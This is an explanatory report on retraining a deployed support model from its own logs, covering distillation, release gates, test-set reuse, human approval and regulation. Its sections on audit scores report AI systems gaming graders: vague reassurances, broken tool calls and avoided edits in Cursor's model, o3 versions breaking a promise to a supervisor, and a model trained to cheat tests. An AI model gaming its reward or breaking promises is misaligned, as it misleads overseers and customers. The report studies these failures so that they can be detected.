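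The student is also trained only on the teacher's good replies, which is a problem when it makes a mistake. Suppose a refund takes ten steps and the student has a 3% chance of making a mistake at each. It then makes at least one mistake in 26% of refunds and reaches a situation that the teacher's examples don't contain, such as having just promised a refund to the wrong card. With no example of how to recover, it is likely to make further mistakes.

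*Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called OLIVE. The student begins a task, the teacher takes over partway, and the student trains only on the teacher's part. The loss is the same as above, except that the context includes the student's own beginning. As the student changes, it writes new beginnings.

In simulated tasks with Qwen3-32B as the teacher, OLIVE improved the success rate of the student, Qwen3-1.7B. In ScienceWorld, where an agent carries out science experiments in text, the student's success rate rose from 0.1% to 7.5%, about half the teacher's 15.6%. In the household tasks of ALFWorld, it rose from 19% to 40%. OLIVE needs only text from the teacher. With GPT-5.4-mini as the teacher, it did 13% better on ScienceWorld than training on that model's complete demonstrations.

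The shop's logs already contain such beginnings. The auditor could continue each failed conversation from the turn after the mistake, and the student would learn to correct a false promise as well as to avoid one.

### Token probabilities on the student's own answers

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the whole answer and the teacher gives a probability for each token. Training minimises

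Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_{<t}) ‖ π_T(· | x, y_{<t}) )

where π_T is the teacher and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token lie from the teacher's. A common shortcut looks only at the token that the student chose and gives it the advantage ln π_T(y_t) − ln π(y_t). If the student gave "30" a probability of 95% and the teacher gives it 1%, the advantage is −4.6. Where the two models agree, it is zero, so training concentrates on the wrong word.

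The teacher has to provide its probabilities for text it didn't write, which excludes services that return only text. It also needs the current return policy in its prompt, or it may favour "30" as well.

A stronger model isn't necessarily a good teacher. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable teacher in the comparison failed. A teacher's success depended on whether it gave higher probabilities to the tokens in the student's correct answers than to those in the wrong ones. The shop could test a teacher for this before training, using answers that people have already judged.

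The method is also poor at teaching facts. In the synthetic experiments of *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), four models learned a new skill and got more than 95% of their answers exactly right, but none got past about 30% when the answers depended on facts they didn't know. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that training mostly shifts probability among answers the student could already produce. A new fact, such as a changed return window, therefore belongs in the help page or the prompt, and training should teach the student to look it up there.

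Another weakness appears after the student's first mistake. Once the student has wrongly written "you have 30 days", the teacher treats those words as part of the answer and may rate "so you can still return it" as a likely continuation. Training then rewards the student for reasoning consistently from its mistake.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such false starts dominate in *Correcting or Continuing?*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 904 mathematics problems, none of which it solved more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even as the student's probabilities moved closer to the teacher's. The same training code raised a smaller model's accuracy on easier problems from 43.6% to 48.2%.

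The size of the harm is uncertain. The main test had only 30 problems, and three repeats of one configuration changed accuracy by 0, −7 and −20 points. Two of the eight configurations used other training methods, and the results from the five most comparable ones alone aren't statistically significant (p = 0.063). The successful run used a different student and test, so the choice of problems may not explain its success.

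A student can learn from its own answers without continually writing new ones. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from the student once, before training, and reused them throughout. This worked better than sampling new answers during training for 14 of 17 student-teacher pairs, and training was up to 11 times faster. With Qwen3-4B as the student, reusing answers raised average accuracy on four mathematics competitions from 18% to 57%, compared with 45% for sampling new ones. The new answers tended to grow longer and less like what the teacher would write, especially when the two models wrote differently from the start.

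That is encouraging for the shop, because its logged replies also came from the student before retraining. But Zhao and colleagues used a general set of problems, while a log of failures contains mostly false starts. The shop should include successful replies too.

### Why failures alone make a poor training set

Training only on failures causes problems with the other signals too. Suppose the shop collects 500 wrong replies to questions about returns, and the right answer to nearly every question is "no". The student can reduce its loss by refusing every return, including those on day 10. It may also forget how to answer delivery questions, because training changes the weights that produce those answers and the new data contains no delivery examples to preserve them.

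The usual remedy is to mix in near-misses and examples from earlier training. For each request to return a lamp after 20 days, the shop adds one where the customer has had the lamp for 10 days and the answer is "yes". Reusing the earlier examples, which is called replay, protects the student's other skills.

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, April 2026) automates this process. The system runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and retrains small models from logs that a judge or a person has marked. The researchers work at Fastino Labs, which builds the product.

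The agent groups the failures by cause and sets aside those that training can't fix, such as faulty prompts and ambiguous requests. It then probes the deployed model with new examples to confirm each weakness, and builds a training set with this mix:

- 40–60% correct examples, including corrected failures
- 25–35% hard negatives, which resemble the failures but have a different right answer
- 10–20% replay from the model's previous training data

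No label may appear more than three times as often as any other. For a model that writes text, the full set typically has 500 to 3,000 examples. The shop's auditor finds about 64 real failures a night, so collecting 500 would take eight nights.

Each training run starts from the original base model, so the agent can undo an update by going back to the previous dataset. It accepts a new model only if the model gets at most two previously correct answers wrong in a test sample, and at most two in the previous round's sample.

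That limit is less strict than it sounds. One sample had 198 answers, and a model that gets 1% of all previously correct answers wrong would pass a test of that size 68% of the time. At the shop, that model would cause about 920 new errors a day.

### What Pioneer Agent achieved

In the best-known result, a small model sorted requests into 30 categories, such as "translate" and "flight status", and got 84.9% of 2,999 requests right. The agent found that the model confused "translate" with "change language" and treated most questions beginning "how long" as questions about the time. The agent built 1,254 training examples, and the retrained model scored 99.3%.

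The 84.9% covers all the requests, while the 99.3% covers only the 453 earlier failures, of which the new model got 450 right. Corrected failures were also in the training data, so the 99.3% shows that the model learned its corrections, not that it would do as well on new requests. The new model also kept 197 of the 198 previously correct answers in the sample. The requests came from a public benchmark that Fastino Labs ran through its own platform. The whole run cost about $3.50.

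One of the three remaining errors was a mistake in the benchmark. The agent added 17 examples to fix the other two, but accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so it restored the earlier model. The drop was about four of the 453 cases, which ordinary variation between training runs could also explain, but even then the agent had no reason to keep the update.

Atreja and colleagues also simulated seven deployments with synthetic logs. They added typos, false premises and attacks, and increased the share of harmful examples from 15% to 40% over three stages. The agent filtered the logs, while a naive baseline trained on everything, including some of its own uncorrected mistakes.

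The reported loss of up to 43 points from naive retraining is the final gap between the two methods on trivia questions, where the agent scored 76.1% and naive retraining scored 33.1%. Naive retraining had started at 34.0%, so its own score fell by less than a point. Most of the gap already existed before any noisy logs arrived. Across the seven tests, naive retraining's largest loss from first to last stage was 6.9 points, and on science questions it gained 2.9. The agent could also reject a bad update, whereas naive retraining had to deploy every update.

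A fairer comparison gave every method correct labels. On 572 mathematics questions, training on the agent's data gave 72.2% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for naive retraining. Training only on clean examples gave 71.2%, about six fewer correct answers than with the agent's data. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping bad examples out, which a simpler system could do.

### Which answers are worth labelling?

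Active distillation selects which examples the student sends to its teacher when labels or bandwidth are limited. *Data-Efficient Stream-Based Active Distillation for Scalable Edge Model Deployment* (Manjah, Bary and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 traffic cameras, each with a small vehicle-detection model. The small model first kept roughly the tenth of frames on which it was most confident. A filter then chose a varied subset by repeatedly adding the frame least similar to those already chosen. The student did about as well with one-eighth as many images as one trained on all the stored frames.

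Manjah and colleagues choose confident frames because the teacher also makes mistakes, and its labels tend to be more reliable on clear images. They accept this even though the student should learn more from uncertain frames. It is doubtful that the same reasoning carries over to language, because a customer's question can be easy to read and still depend on a rule that neither model knows.

The filter for variety is more useful to the shop, because training on fifty copies of the lamp question helps the student little more than training on five, and the auditor's budget could go to other faults. But two of the other filters in the study did worse than no filter, so the shop would have to test its choice.

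### When the audit score becomes the target

Training on an auditor's scores teaches the student to write replies that score well, which aren't always the replies customers need. Suppose a tenth of the shop's requests are hard, and the student gets half of them right. The auditor passes 97% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so the student's replies to hard requests pass 58.5% of the time. If a vague reassurance that solves nothing passes 70% of the time, training will favour it. Once the student gives that reply to every hard request, its reported accuracy rises by about 1.2 points while its true accuracy falls by 5 points. Correcting the reported figure with the auditor's old error rates won't reveal the fall, because the auditor now passes wrong answers more often than those rates assume.

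Rewards from live users have also improved a deployed model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. In a live comparison, users kept the model's edits 2.3% more often and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

The model also learned to avoid bad scores. Cursor had discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model began to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later, the model asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Similarly, if a shop's audit leaves out conversations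 that staff take over, the student could learn to hand over every difficult customer.

Jackson and colleagues argue that fooling real users is harder than gaming a simulated test, because users want the job done. That is plausible for code, which soon fails if it is wrong, but less plausible for a promised refund, where an error can take longer to show.

A more capable model may go further and learn to work out what its grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to see in ordinary behaviour, since graders and developers usually want the same thing. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and in the other copy's documents the preferences were reversed.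 For a style f, they measured

gap = rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when users prefer it

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. In another of the paper's tests, the model promises a supervisor not to use a tool and then can't finish its task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

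To check the method, the researchers measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

These were large models with planted beliefs, tested mostly on coding tasks, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. A small support model may never represent its auditor at all, but it can still learn to exploit a gap in the scoring, because ordinary training makes any reply that scores well more likely.

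### Traits passed on through scores

A judge's scores can also transmit preferences that are not in its criteria. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, small Llama and Qwen students wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student, prompted or further trained to prefer one animal, such as elephants. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list, and the student trained on these scores with GRPO. The students never saw the animal's name, and the researchers compared each one with a twin whose judge preferred a different animal.

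In 17 of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, animals and type of list, the student's preference measurably moved towards the judge's animal. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed. Replacing the scores with ranks did not remove it in the two cases they tested.

The next experiment used judges whose prompts expressed a liking for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, six of 12 combinations showed a clear effect, four in the judge's direction and two against it. The effects were small, moving the students' implied choices between the two manners, such as rude or polite, by at most about one percentage point.

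The researchers detected no transfer from judges of another model family or from larger judges with 8 billion parameters. The judge also scored how probable a text was rather than whether it met written criteria. A team with a large auditor from another developer therefore has little reason to worry about this channel, but a team that uses a copy of the student as its judge has reason to. Before training, that team can have the judge score a batch of the student's answers twice, once prompted for a trait and once against it, and check whether the difference in scores would push the student towards the trait.

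### Keeping measurement separate

A sensible rule is to keep one auditor, some criteria and a set of cases out of training. In the example of vague reassurances, the training auditor's grades show a gain of 1.2 points. Grades from a second auditor that catches 80% of those replies would show a loss of about 3.9 points. Grading 200 answers a night with the second auditor would cost about $8 at the first auditor's price. But if the second auditor passes the same reassurances, its grades will show the same false gain, so people still have to label some answers.

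Criteria separate from the training score can come from later events. For example, if the score rewards replies that state the return window, the shop can also track how many customers write again within a week about the same problem. The shop should never add that number to the reward.

A nightly random sample of cases can, however, measure the current student and become training data the next day, because the student answered those requests before it learned from them. The 99.3% result shows the danger of testing the retrained student on the same requests. To test the retrained student, the shop should set aside whole conversations and any near-copies, because two messages from one customer may contain the same answer.

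Even a separate test needs strict grading. Yang and colleagues found that an apparent gain of 11.7 points shrank to 0.8 when they required a verified final answer. Prompts that leaked the solution inflated other gains by 10 to 20%.

A test set also overstates the winner's accuracy if the shop uses it to choose between candidates. Suppose 20 retrained students are all 92% accurate and make independent errors. On 200 test cases, the best scorer will typically land about 3.6 points above its true accuracy. The shop can avoid this by using a fresh set of cases for the final comparison.

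None of these studies directly compares operators that keep a separate auditor with operators that don't, so the evidence for the rule comes from the failures described above. A separate auditor also can't expose a student that behaves well whenever it expects a grader. Auditing live traffic offers some protection, because the student replies before the random sample is drawn and can't tell which answers the auditor will read.

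## What must a retrained model pass before it is released?

A retrained student has to pass a release gate, a series of tests and approvals, before it replaces the model that customers use. At the online shop, the gate could have these steps, with the cheapest ones first:

| Step | What the shop does | A fault this can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Both students answer recent requests that neither trained on | The new student knows its training cases but answers new requests no better |
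| Earlier successes | The new student answers requests that the old one got right | It now gets delivery questions wrong |
| Limits per slice | The shop compares the two within each language and topic | It is better on average but worse in Portuguese |
| Side-by-side running | The new student answers live requests, but customers see only the old one's replies | It misreads the dates that the live payment tool returns |
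| Small share of traffic | 5% of customers get the new student | Its replies confuse people, who then write again |
| Full release | Everyone gets the new student | It makes a rare error, or the servers slow down under the full load |
| Stored old version | The shop keeps the old student ready to restore | None, but it limits how long any fault lasts |

The held-out cases should come from requests that arrived after the shop fixed the training data. The nightly audit supplies about 7,000 of these a week, with the old student's answers already graded.

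The second step is necessary because average accuracy can rise even when the new student gets some answers wrong that the old one got right. If the new student fixes 6 answers in 100 and breaks 4, accuracy rises from 92% to 94%, but more than 4% of the customers who used to get a right answer now get a wrong one. To show with 95% confidence that the new student breaks fewer than 1% of the old student's right answers, the shop needs to test about 300 of them if none break, or about 630 if two do. Even an unchanged model gets some answers wrong that it got right on an earlier run, so the shop should run the old student twice, measure how often this happens, and set the limit above that rate.

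### Limits for each slice

Let D̂ be the new student's measured accuracy in a slice minus the old student's, σ the standard error of that difference, and ε the largest drop the shop tolerates. A lenient gate blocks the release only if the tests show harm, so the new student passes when

D̂ + 1.645σ ≥ −ε

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that there is no serious harm:

D̂ − 1.645σ ≥ −ε

Suppose a slice has 200 test cases, the team tolerates a drop of 2 points, and the new student is really 5 points worse. On 10% of the cases, exactly one of the two students is right. The lenient gate then passes the new student 61% of the time, and the non-inferiority test passes it about 0.1% of the time. With fewer cases, σ grows, which makes the lenient gate easier to pass and the non-inferiority test harder.

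In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated an update that was slightly over the limit in one of 32 slices. The lenient gate released it in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. The non-inferiority test doesn't need a stricter threshold when there are more slices, because a harmful model has to pass the test on the slice it damages.

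But a good model has to pass every slice too. In the example with 200 cases, a student exactly as good as the old one passes a slice only 23% of the time, and would almost never pass ten such slices. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on real digit-recognition data, they had too few test cases and kept the old model in every run. For an equally good student to have an 80% chance of passing one slice, the test needs about 1,500 cases with a tolerance of 2 points, or about 250 with a tolerance of 5. The shop should probably keep the tight tolerance for a few slices where mistakes are expensive, such as refunds, and accept a wider one elsewhere.

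### Running the new model beside the old one

When the new student runs unseen beside the old one, both answer the same live requests, so the shop can make a paired comparison. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, points out that this can save most of the labels. If the two students make the same decision on a request, they are both right or both wrong, so

|difference in accuracy| ≤ share of requests on which they disagree

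If the retrained and deployed students agree on 99% of requests, accuracy can't have fallen by more than 1 point, whatever the right answers are. In replayed tests, 56% of harmless updates passed this way without any labels. When the students disagreed too often for that, the method took a median of 327 labels, all on requests where they disagreed, compared with 2,906 for labelling requests at random.

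The method works only if the output is a definite decision, such as a category or an amount of money. Two replies to a complaint will nearly always differ in wording, but the shop could still compare the students' decisions, such as whether to grant a refund, for how much, and whether to call in a member of staff.

Running the new student alongside the old one has two limits. The customer responds to the old student's reply, so the shop never finds out how the conversation would have gone with the new one. The shop also can't observe the effects of the new student's actions, because it has to block them to avoid errors such as giving a customer two refunds.

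A canary release covers both. The shop gives the new student to 5% of customers, assigning versions by customer so that nobody switches between them halfway through a complaint. If the new student fails on 20% of requests instead of 8%, the canary release causes 600 extra bad answers a day, whereas a full release would cause 12,000. Auditing 500 answers from each student in a day would almost certainly reveal a fault of this size.

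Small differences are harder to detect in the canary because the two students serve different customers. Detecting a 2-point change takes about 2,500 graded answers from each student, compared with about 1,500 shared requests in the side-by-side test. The shop should therefore measure accuracy before the canary and use the canary mainly to watch customer behavior, such as whether people write again or ask for a person.

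Some faults, such as promised refunds that never arrive, take weeks to surface, so the shop has to keep the old student available for at least that long. It needs to store the old student's prompt, tool settings and serving software along with the weights, and to rehearse restoring them. A quick workaround can also help. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a corrupted search index that took hours to rebuild. LinkedIn could recover in minutes by redirecting queries to a set of documents known to be safe.

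### Why repeated gates need an error budget

Errors add up over repeated gates just as false alarms do over repeated tests. If a useless update, one that improves nothing, has a 5% chance of passing and the shop tries one every week, the chance that at least one passes within a year is about 93%, even if every test uses new cases. One remedy is to set an error budget for the whole series, for instance a 5% chance of ever approving a useless update, and divide it among the tests. If the shop knows that there will be 52 tests, each can have an equal share, as in the Bonferroni correction. If it doesn't, the r-th test can have

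δ_r = 6δ / (π²r²)

where δ is the total budget. These shares add up to δ however many updates follow.

Smaller shares demand stronger evidence. Suppose an update really does raise accuracy by 2 points, and exactly one of the two students is right on 10% of requests. To give this update an 80% chance of passing, the shop needs the following number of test cases:

| Rule | Chance that a useless update ever passes | Test cases in week 1 | Test cases in week 52 |
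|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in every test | 93% after a year | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Equal shares for 52 tests | At most 5% | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| Shrinking shares | At most 5%, with no end date | 1,800 | 6,400 |

A week of nightly audits would produce enough auditor verdicts to reach even the last figure, but not enough human labels. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how often a gate accepts good updates as well as how often it accepts bad ones. The gate in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) can in principle hold back every update indefinitely. Trying 12 updates a year instead of 52 also helps, lowering the 93% to 46% before any correction.

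The same arithmetic applies when the shop trains several candidates and picks one. Zhang and colleagues simulated choosing among 100 candidates, all slightly harmful. The gate released a harmful candidate in 97.5% of trials without a correction for the number of candidates, and in 3.0% with the correction.

An update that neither helps nor harms wastes little more than the shop's work in releasing it. If labels are scarce, it makes sense to prioritize enforcing the limit on harm and accept weaker evidence of improvement.

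### Test sets wear out

The error budget assumes that the test cases had no influence on the update. This no longer holds if the shop tests every update on the same cases, because each result affects what it tries next. Even if nobody trains on the cases, the updates that pass will increasingly be ones that happen to do well on those particular cases.

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a loop in which a language model repairs the prompts and document search of an agent that answers questions about long chat histories. The loop used 50 questions to write and first test its repairs, then checked them on 100 held-out questions. In one run, accuracy rose from 70% to 88% on the first 50 questions but by only 4 percentage points on the held-out ones. Nakajima puts the ordinary variation between runs at 2 to 4 points, so the held-out gain could be partly luck.

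Five further runs used other splits of the same benchmark. Four ended 5 to 10 points higher on held-out questions. In the fifth, the loop approved six changes in a row but gained only 1 point, with seven answers fixed and six broken. The held-out gate accepted any change that didn't lower the held-out score, so a change with no effect would pass at least half the time. Across the five runs, this gate rejected only 2 of 44 proposed changes, while the test on the first 50 questions rejected 27. Nakajima suggests a higher threshold and a rule for stopping once progress levels off.

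Replacing the test cases each time is the simplest solution, but it is expensive if people have to label them. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, developed a method called REUSE that keeps one test set. The system that proposes updates learns only whether each one passed, not its score or which cases it failed. The test set can then influence later updates only through the sequence of past decisions, and the method divides the error budget over every sequence that could have occurred. If p updates have passed before round t, and each round has K candidates, each candidate gets

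δ_{t,p} = α·w_t·v_p / [ C(t − 1, p) · K^{p+1} ]

where α is the total budget, C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to place p approvals among the earlier rounds, and w_t and v_p are weights that each add up to at most 1.

In the experiments, a small language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest types. Each run had 200 rounds. With a test set of 2,000 cases, the results over 30 runs included:

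| Gate | Approved changes per run | Approvals that did not really help, all runs | Final gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Equal shares of one 5% budget | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

REUSE probably beat equal shares because it gives most of its budget to the early rounds, when large improvements are still available. But taking the best score produced the same final gain, even though about a fifth of its approvals were mistakes. Those mistakes must have been small, or later changes must have made up for them. Mistaken approvals may do more harm in a support assistant, where a lost skill can go unnoticed for months.

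With one candidate a week and ten approvals so far, the shop would need roughly 22,000 cases in week 52 to detect a 2-point gain under REUSE. That is over three times as many as with fresh cases, but the same 22,000 could serve all year. The guarantee holds only if developers don't look at the failed cases. Like any fixed test set, this one goes out of date. For a shop with plenty of traffic, fresh cases are the better choice for routine tests, and reuse makes more sense for a small set that experts have labelled.

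### Five gates compared

Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, studied gates for AI systems that analyse experiments. One system decides whether a generic medicine delivers its active substance like the original. The other decides whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. Each may wrongly say yes in at most 5% of the cases where the right answer is no. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one change per round for ten rounds, and the researchers ran every gate 20 times on each system:

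| Gate | Medicine: runs that broke the 5% limit | App features: runs that broke the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% |
| Release if the system detects more true effects | 100% | 95% |
| Same simulated cases every time | 20% | 0% |
| Choose once from a list approved in advance | 0% | 0% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 0% |

The second gate did worse than no gate on the app. It rewarded a system for answering yes more often, since that alone can increase the number of real improvements it detects. In one run, the error rate reached 81.7%. The shop would make the same mistake if it released whichever student resolved the most refund requests, because a student that grants every refund would be chosen.

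The fourth gate, an existing method named Learn then Test, stayed within the limit but couldn't approve ideas outside its list. It reached 52% and 80% of an ideal gate's detection power. Continual validation, the researchers' own method, reached 82% and 96%. It freezes each new version, simulates new cases in which the right answer is no, and calculates an upper bound on the error rate in every scenario. It releases the version only if all these bounds are below 4.52%, slightly under the target. The confidence levels follow the shrinking shares described above, so the risk of ever releasing a version with an error rate above 4.52% in those scenarios is at most 0.5%.

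The fixed set of cases worked for the app because it happened to cover every scenario in which a proposed change did harm. For the medicine, the set missed some of the harm. Continual validation has a milder form of this weakness. A few error rates rose to as much as 5.8% when data was missing in ways it hadn't simulated.

The method suits statistics because a program can generate unlimited cases with known answers. The shop can do this for some tasks, such as return requests with random purchase dates, but not for angry complaints. It can still follow the method's order by freezing the new student before collecting the test cases.

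### Did the update change only what it was meant to?

A student that passes every accuracy test may still have changed in places where nobody intended it to. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose that the developer declare the scope of an update before training, for instance "questions about returns", and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the declaration so that nobody can redraw it later. They then measure leakage:

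λ = P(the new model decides differently | the request is outside the declared scope)

This requires no labels, because it only compares two models. Improvements outside the scope count as leakage too.

The researchers trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and tested them mainly on multiple-choice questions from eleven areas. When they used the common LoRA method to update a model for one subject or one rule, only about 7% to 36% of the resulting changes fell inside the declared scope. A medical update to Qwen2.5-7B changed 22.1% of its answers to medical questions and 9.9% of its answers to everything else. Accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, which hid the fact that 7.7% of those answers had switched between right and wrong.

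Another update was meant to file science and technology news under "Business". It did so for 83% of the articles, but 90% of all its changes were outside news classification. "Business" was always option C in the training data, and the model had partly learned to prefer the letter C. Shuffling the options reduced leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%.

A remedy called anchoring worked better. During training, it penalises the new model for departing from the old one's probabilities on unlabelled requests:

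loss = loss on the new task + β · KL( old model ‖ new model )

where KL is the measure of divergence introduced earlier and β sets its weight. Anchoring cut leakage from 21.8% to 1.6% for the news rule and from 9.9% to 3.3% for the medical update, though part of the small medical gain was lost on one of the two main models. These requests had to be in the same format as the live traffic. When the researchers applied four updates in a row to Qwen2.5-7B, its decisions outside all the declared scopes had changed on 19.0% of requests without anchoring and 4.3% with it.

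To certify that leakage is below 2%, an operator needs 451 unlabelled requests outside the scope if no decision changes, and more if some do. Most anchored updates passed at a 5% limit after a few hundred to a few thousand requests, and the same was true on a held-out set of questions.

None of this worked for open-ended chat. Even without an update, grouping requests differently on the server changed the substance of 11% to 21% of the model's replies, so no update could pass. For the shop, such a certificate could cover decisions like granting a refund, but not the wording of a reply.

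### How much can run without a person?

A highly automated process updates the prompts and document search of LinkedIn's support agent, leaving the underlying model unchanged. A program generates new prompts from the best earlier ones, and model judges score them. The cycle usually runs once a week. A new version goes live after regression tests and a staged release, and the system can restore the previous version if a safeguard fails. Wang and colleagues treat the company's business rules as fixed, so the system discards any prompt that violates them. They describe no step at which a person approves each release.

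In a two-week trial, the share of product questions resolved without a human agent rose from 33.7% to 42.7%, and the share of cancellations rose from 61.9% to 66.6%. The trial compared the entire new system with a hand-written predecessor, so it doesn't show whether releasing without approval is safe. A conversation can also end without a human agent because the customer believed a wrong answer, although customer satisfaction did not fall.

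Tantular Cyber, an open-source tool that checks program code for security flaws, takes the opposite approach. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) sets out a plan in which the loop runs automatically up to the gate, but no model reaches users without human approval. One role proposes changes, another runs the jobs, an independent evaluator holds the test data, and a review board decides on the release. A candidate's quality counts only after it passes fixed limits on safety, leaked secrets and reliability. The loop hasn't run yet, so there are no results to compare with LinkedIn's.

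Speed is the main argument for automatic release. In the earlier example, a retrained student would save the shop about $800 a day, so waiting three days for a signature would cost $2,400. A person who reads twenty replies can't detect a 2-point decline anyway. A written rule also makes it harder for a keen developer to excuse a poor result. A shorter prompt seemed to raise the share of Tantular's explanations that matched the evidence from 56% to 72%, but it failed a rule set in advance because the suggested fixes had become worse. Part of the apparent gain came from explanations that cited no evidence.

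The argument for having a person approve each release is that a gate tests only what someone thought to measure. Expert testers had doubts about OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o that no planned test captured, but people still decided to release it. A person's approval is therefore of little use unless that person has the time and authority to say no. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording what changed, why, who approved it and what happened afterwards, which at least makes it possible to learn from a bad decision.

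The shop retrains so rarely that a person can take an hour to review each release, and should. A company that updates several times a day can't do this, but it can reasonably release models automatically if errors show up quickly and it can reverse a change within minutes. In both cases, people should decide on any change to the gate, the grading criteria or the student's permission to spend money, because a loop that can loosen its own tests could release a model that should have failed them.

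### What the law requires

Three provisions of the EU's AI Act are relevant to this kind of loop. They apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, education and credit assessment. A shop's support assistant would not normally be covered, but a bank using the same loop for a model that assesses loan applications would have to comply.

Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loops. Suppose the bank's student rejects applicants from one district, and the bank retrains it only on granted loans. The training data would not show that many of the rejected applicants would have repaid. The bank would need evidence that doesn't depend on the student's decisions, such as independent reviews of a random sample of rejections.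 The Act doesn't define "continue to learn", so a careful provider would assume that regular retraining counts.

Article 43(4) requires a substantially modified system to undergo a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The bank would therefore have to write down before release what retraining may change, which data it will use and which tests each version must pass. Usama and Qadir note that this exemption depends on evidence that an update stayed within its declared limits, and their results suggest that ordinary retraining often wouldn't stay within them.

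Article 72 requires providers to monitor a system throughout its life under a documented plan proportionate to the risk. A live audit with a random sample, human labels and stored results would supply much of what the plan needs. Balachandran designed the records from each side-by-side test to serve as evidence for this purpose.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products, according to the leasing federation Leaseurope's summary of the final text. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay covers the bulk of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III,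 which contains Articles 15 and 43. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so providers should check its start date separately.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices that contain AI. The maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application for each one. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

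If the student model read medical scans, its maker would have to choose the sources of new training data, choose the separate test data and set the pass marks before the first retraining. It couldn't later lower a pass mark to let through a promising version that had narrowly failed. The FDA's guidance covers both automatic and manual updates, so a plan can in principle allow a release without individual approval.

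## What happened when a company ran the whole loop on live customers?

Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery service outside mainland China, ran the whole loop on real customers between July and October 2026. A 31-billion-parameter student shared after-sales support traffic with the model Keeta wanted it to replace, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (Fortune, 2026). After five updates, the student's rate of confirmed failures had fallen from 6.42% to 1.97%, below GPT-5.4's 4.60%, and customers rated the two about equally. The fall in failures is harder to interpret than the ratings, because the same inspection procedure found the failures used to train the student and counted the ones that remained.

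The service covers Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Hong Kong and four smaller Gulf states. *美团三季度扭亏为盈，称外卖行业迎来拐点* (陆, 2026) reports that it made a profit in Saudi Arabia for the third quarter as a whole and is expanding from 11 to 32 cities in Brazil. Customers write in several languages about missing items, cold food, late couriers and refunds.

Keeta built the first version, V0, from the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B. Another model screened out logged conversations with visible errors, and Keeta trained V0 to imitate roughly 15,000 of the rest, all from the existing system. One type of request made up 37.8% of an early snapshot, so Keeta spread the training examples evenly over regions and request types. V0 passed 93% of simulated support cases, compared with 79% for the untuned model. But it had a higher rate of confirmed failures than the untuned model (6.42% against 5.59%), and its customers were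 less satisfied than GPT-5.4's. Jiang and colleagues explain that imitation taught V0 the procedures, but not how to avoid errors that appear only once it acts on its own.

### From a conversation to a confirmed failure
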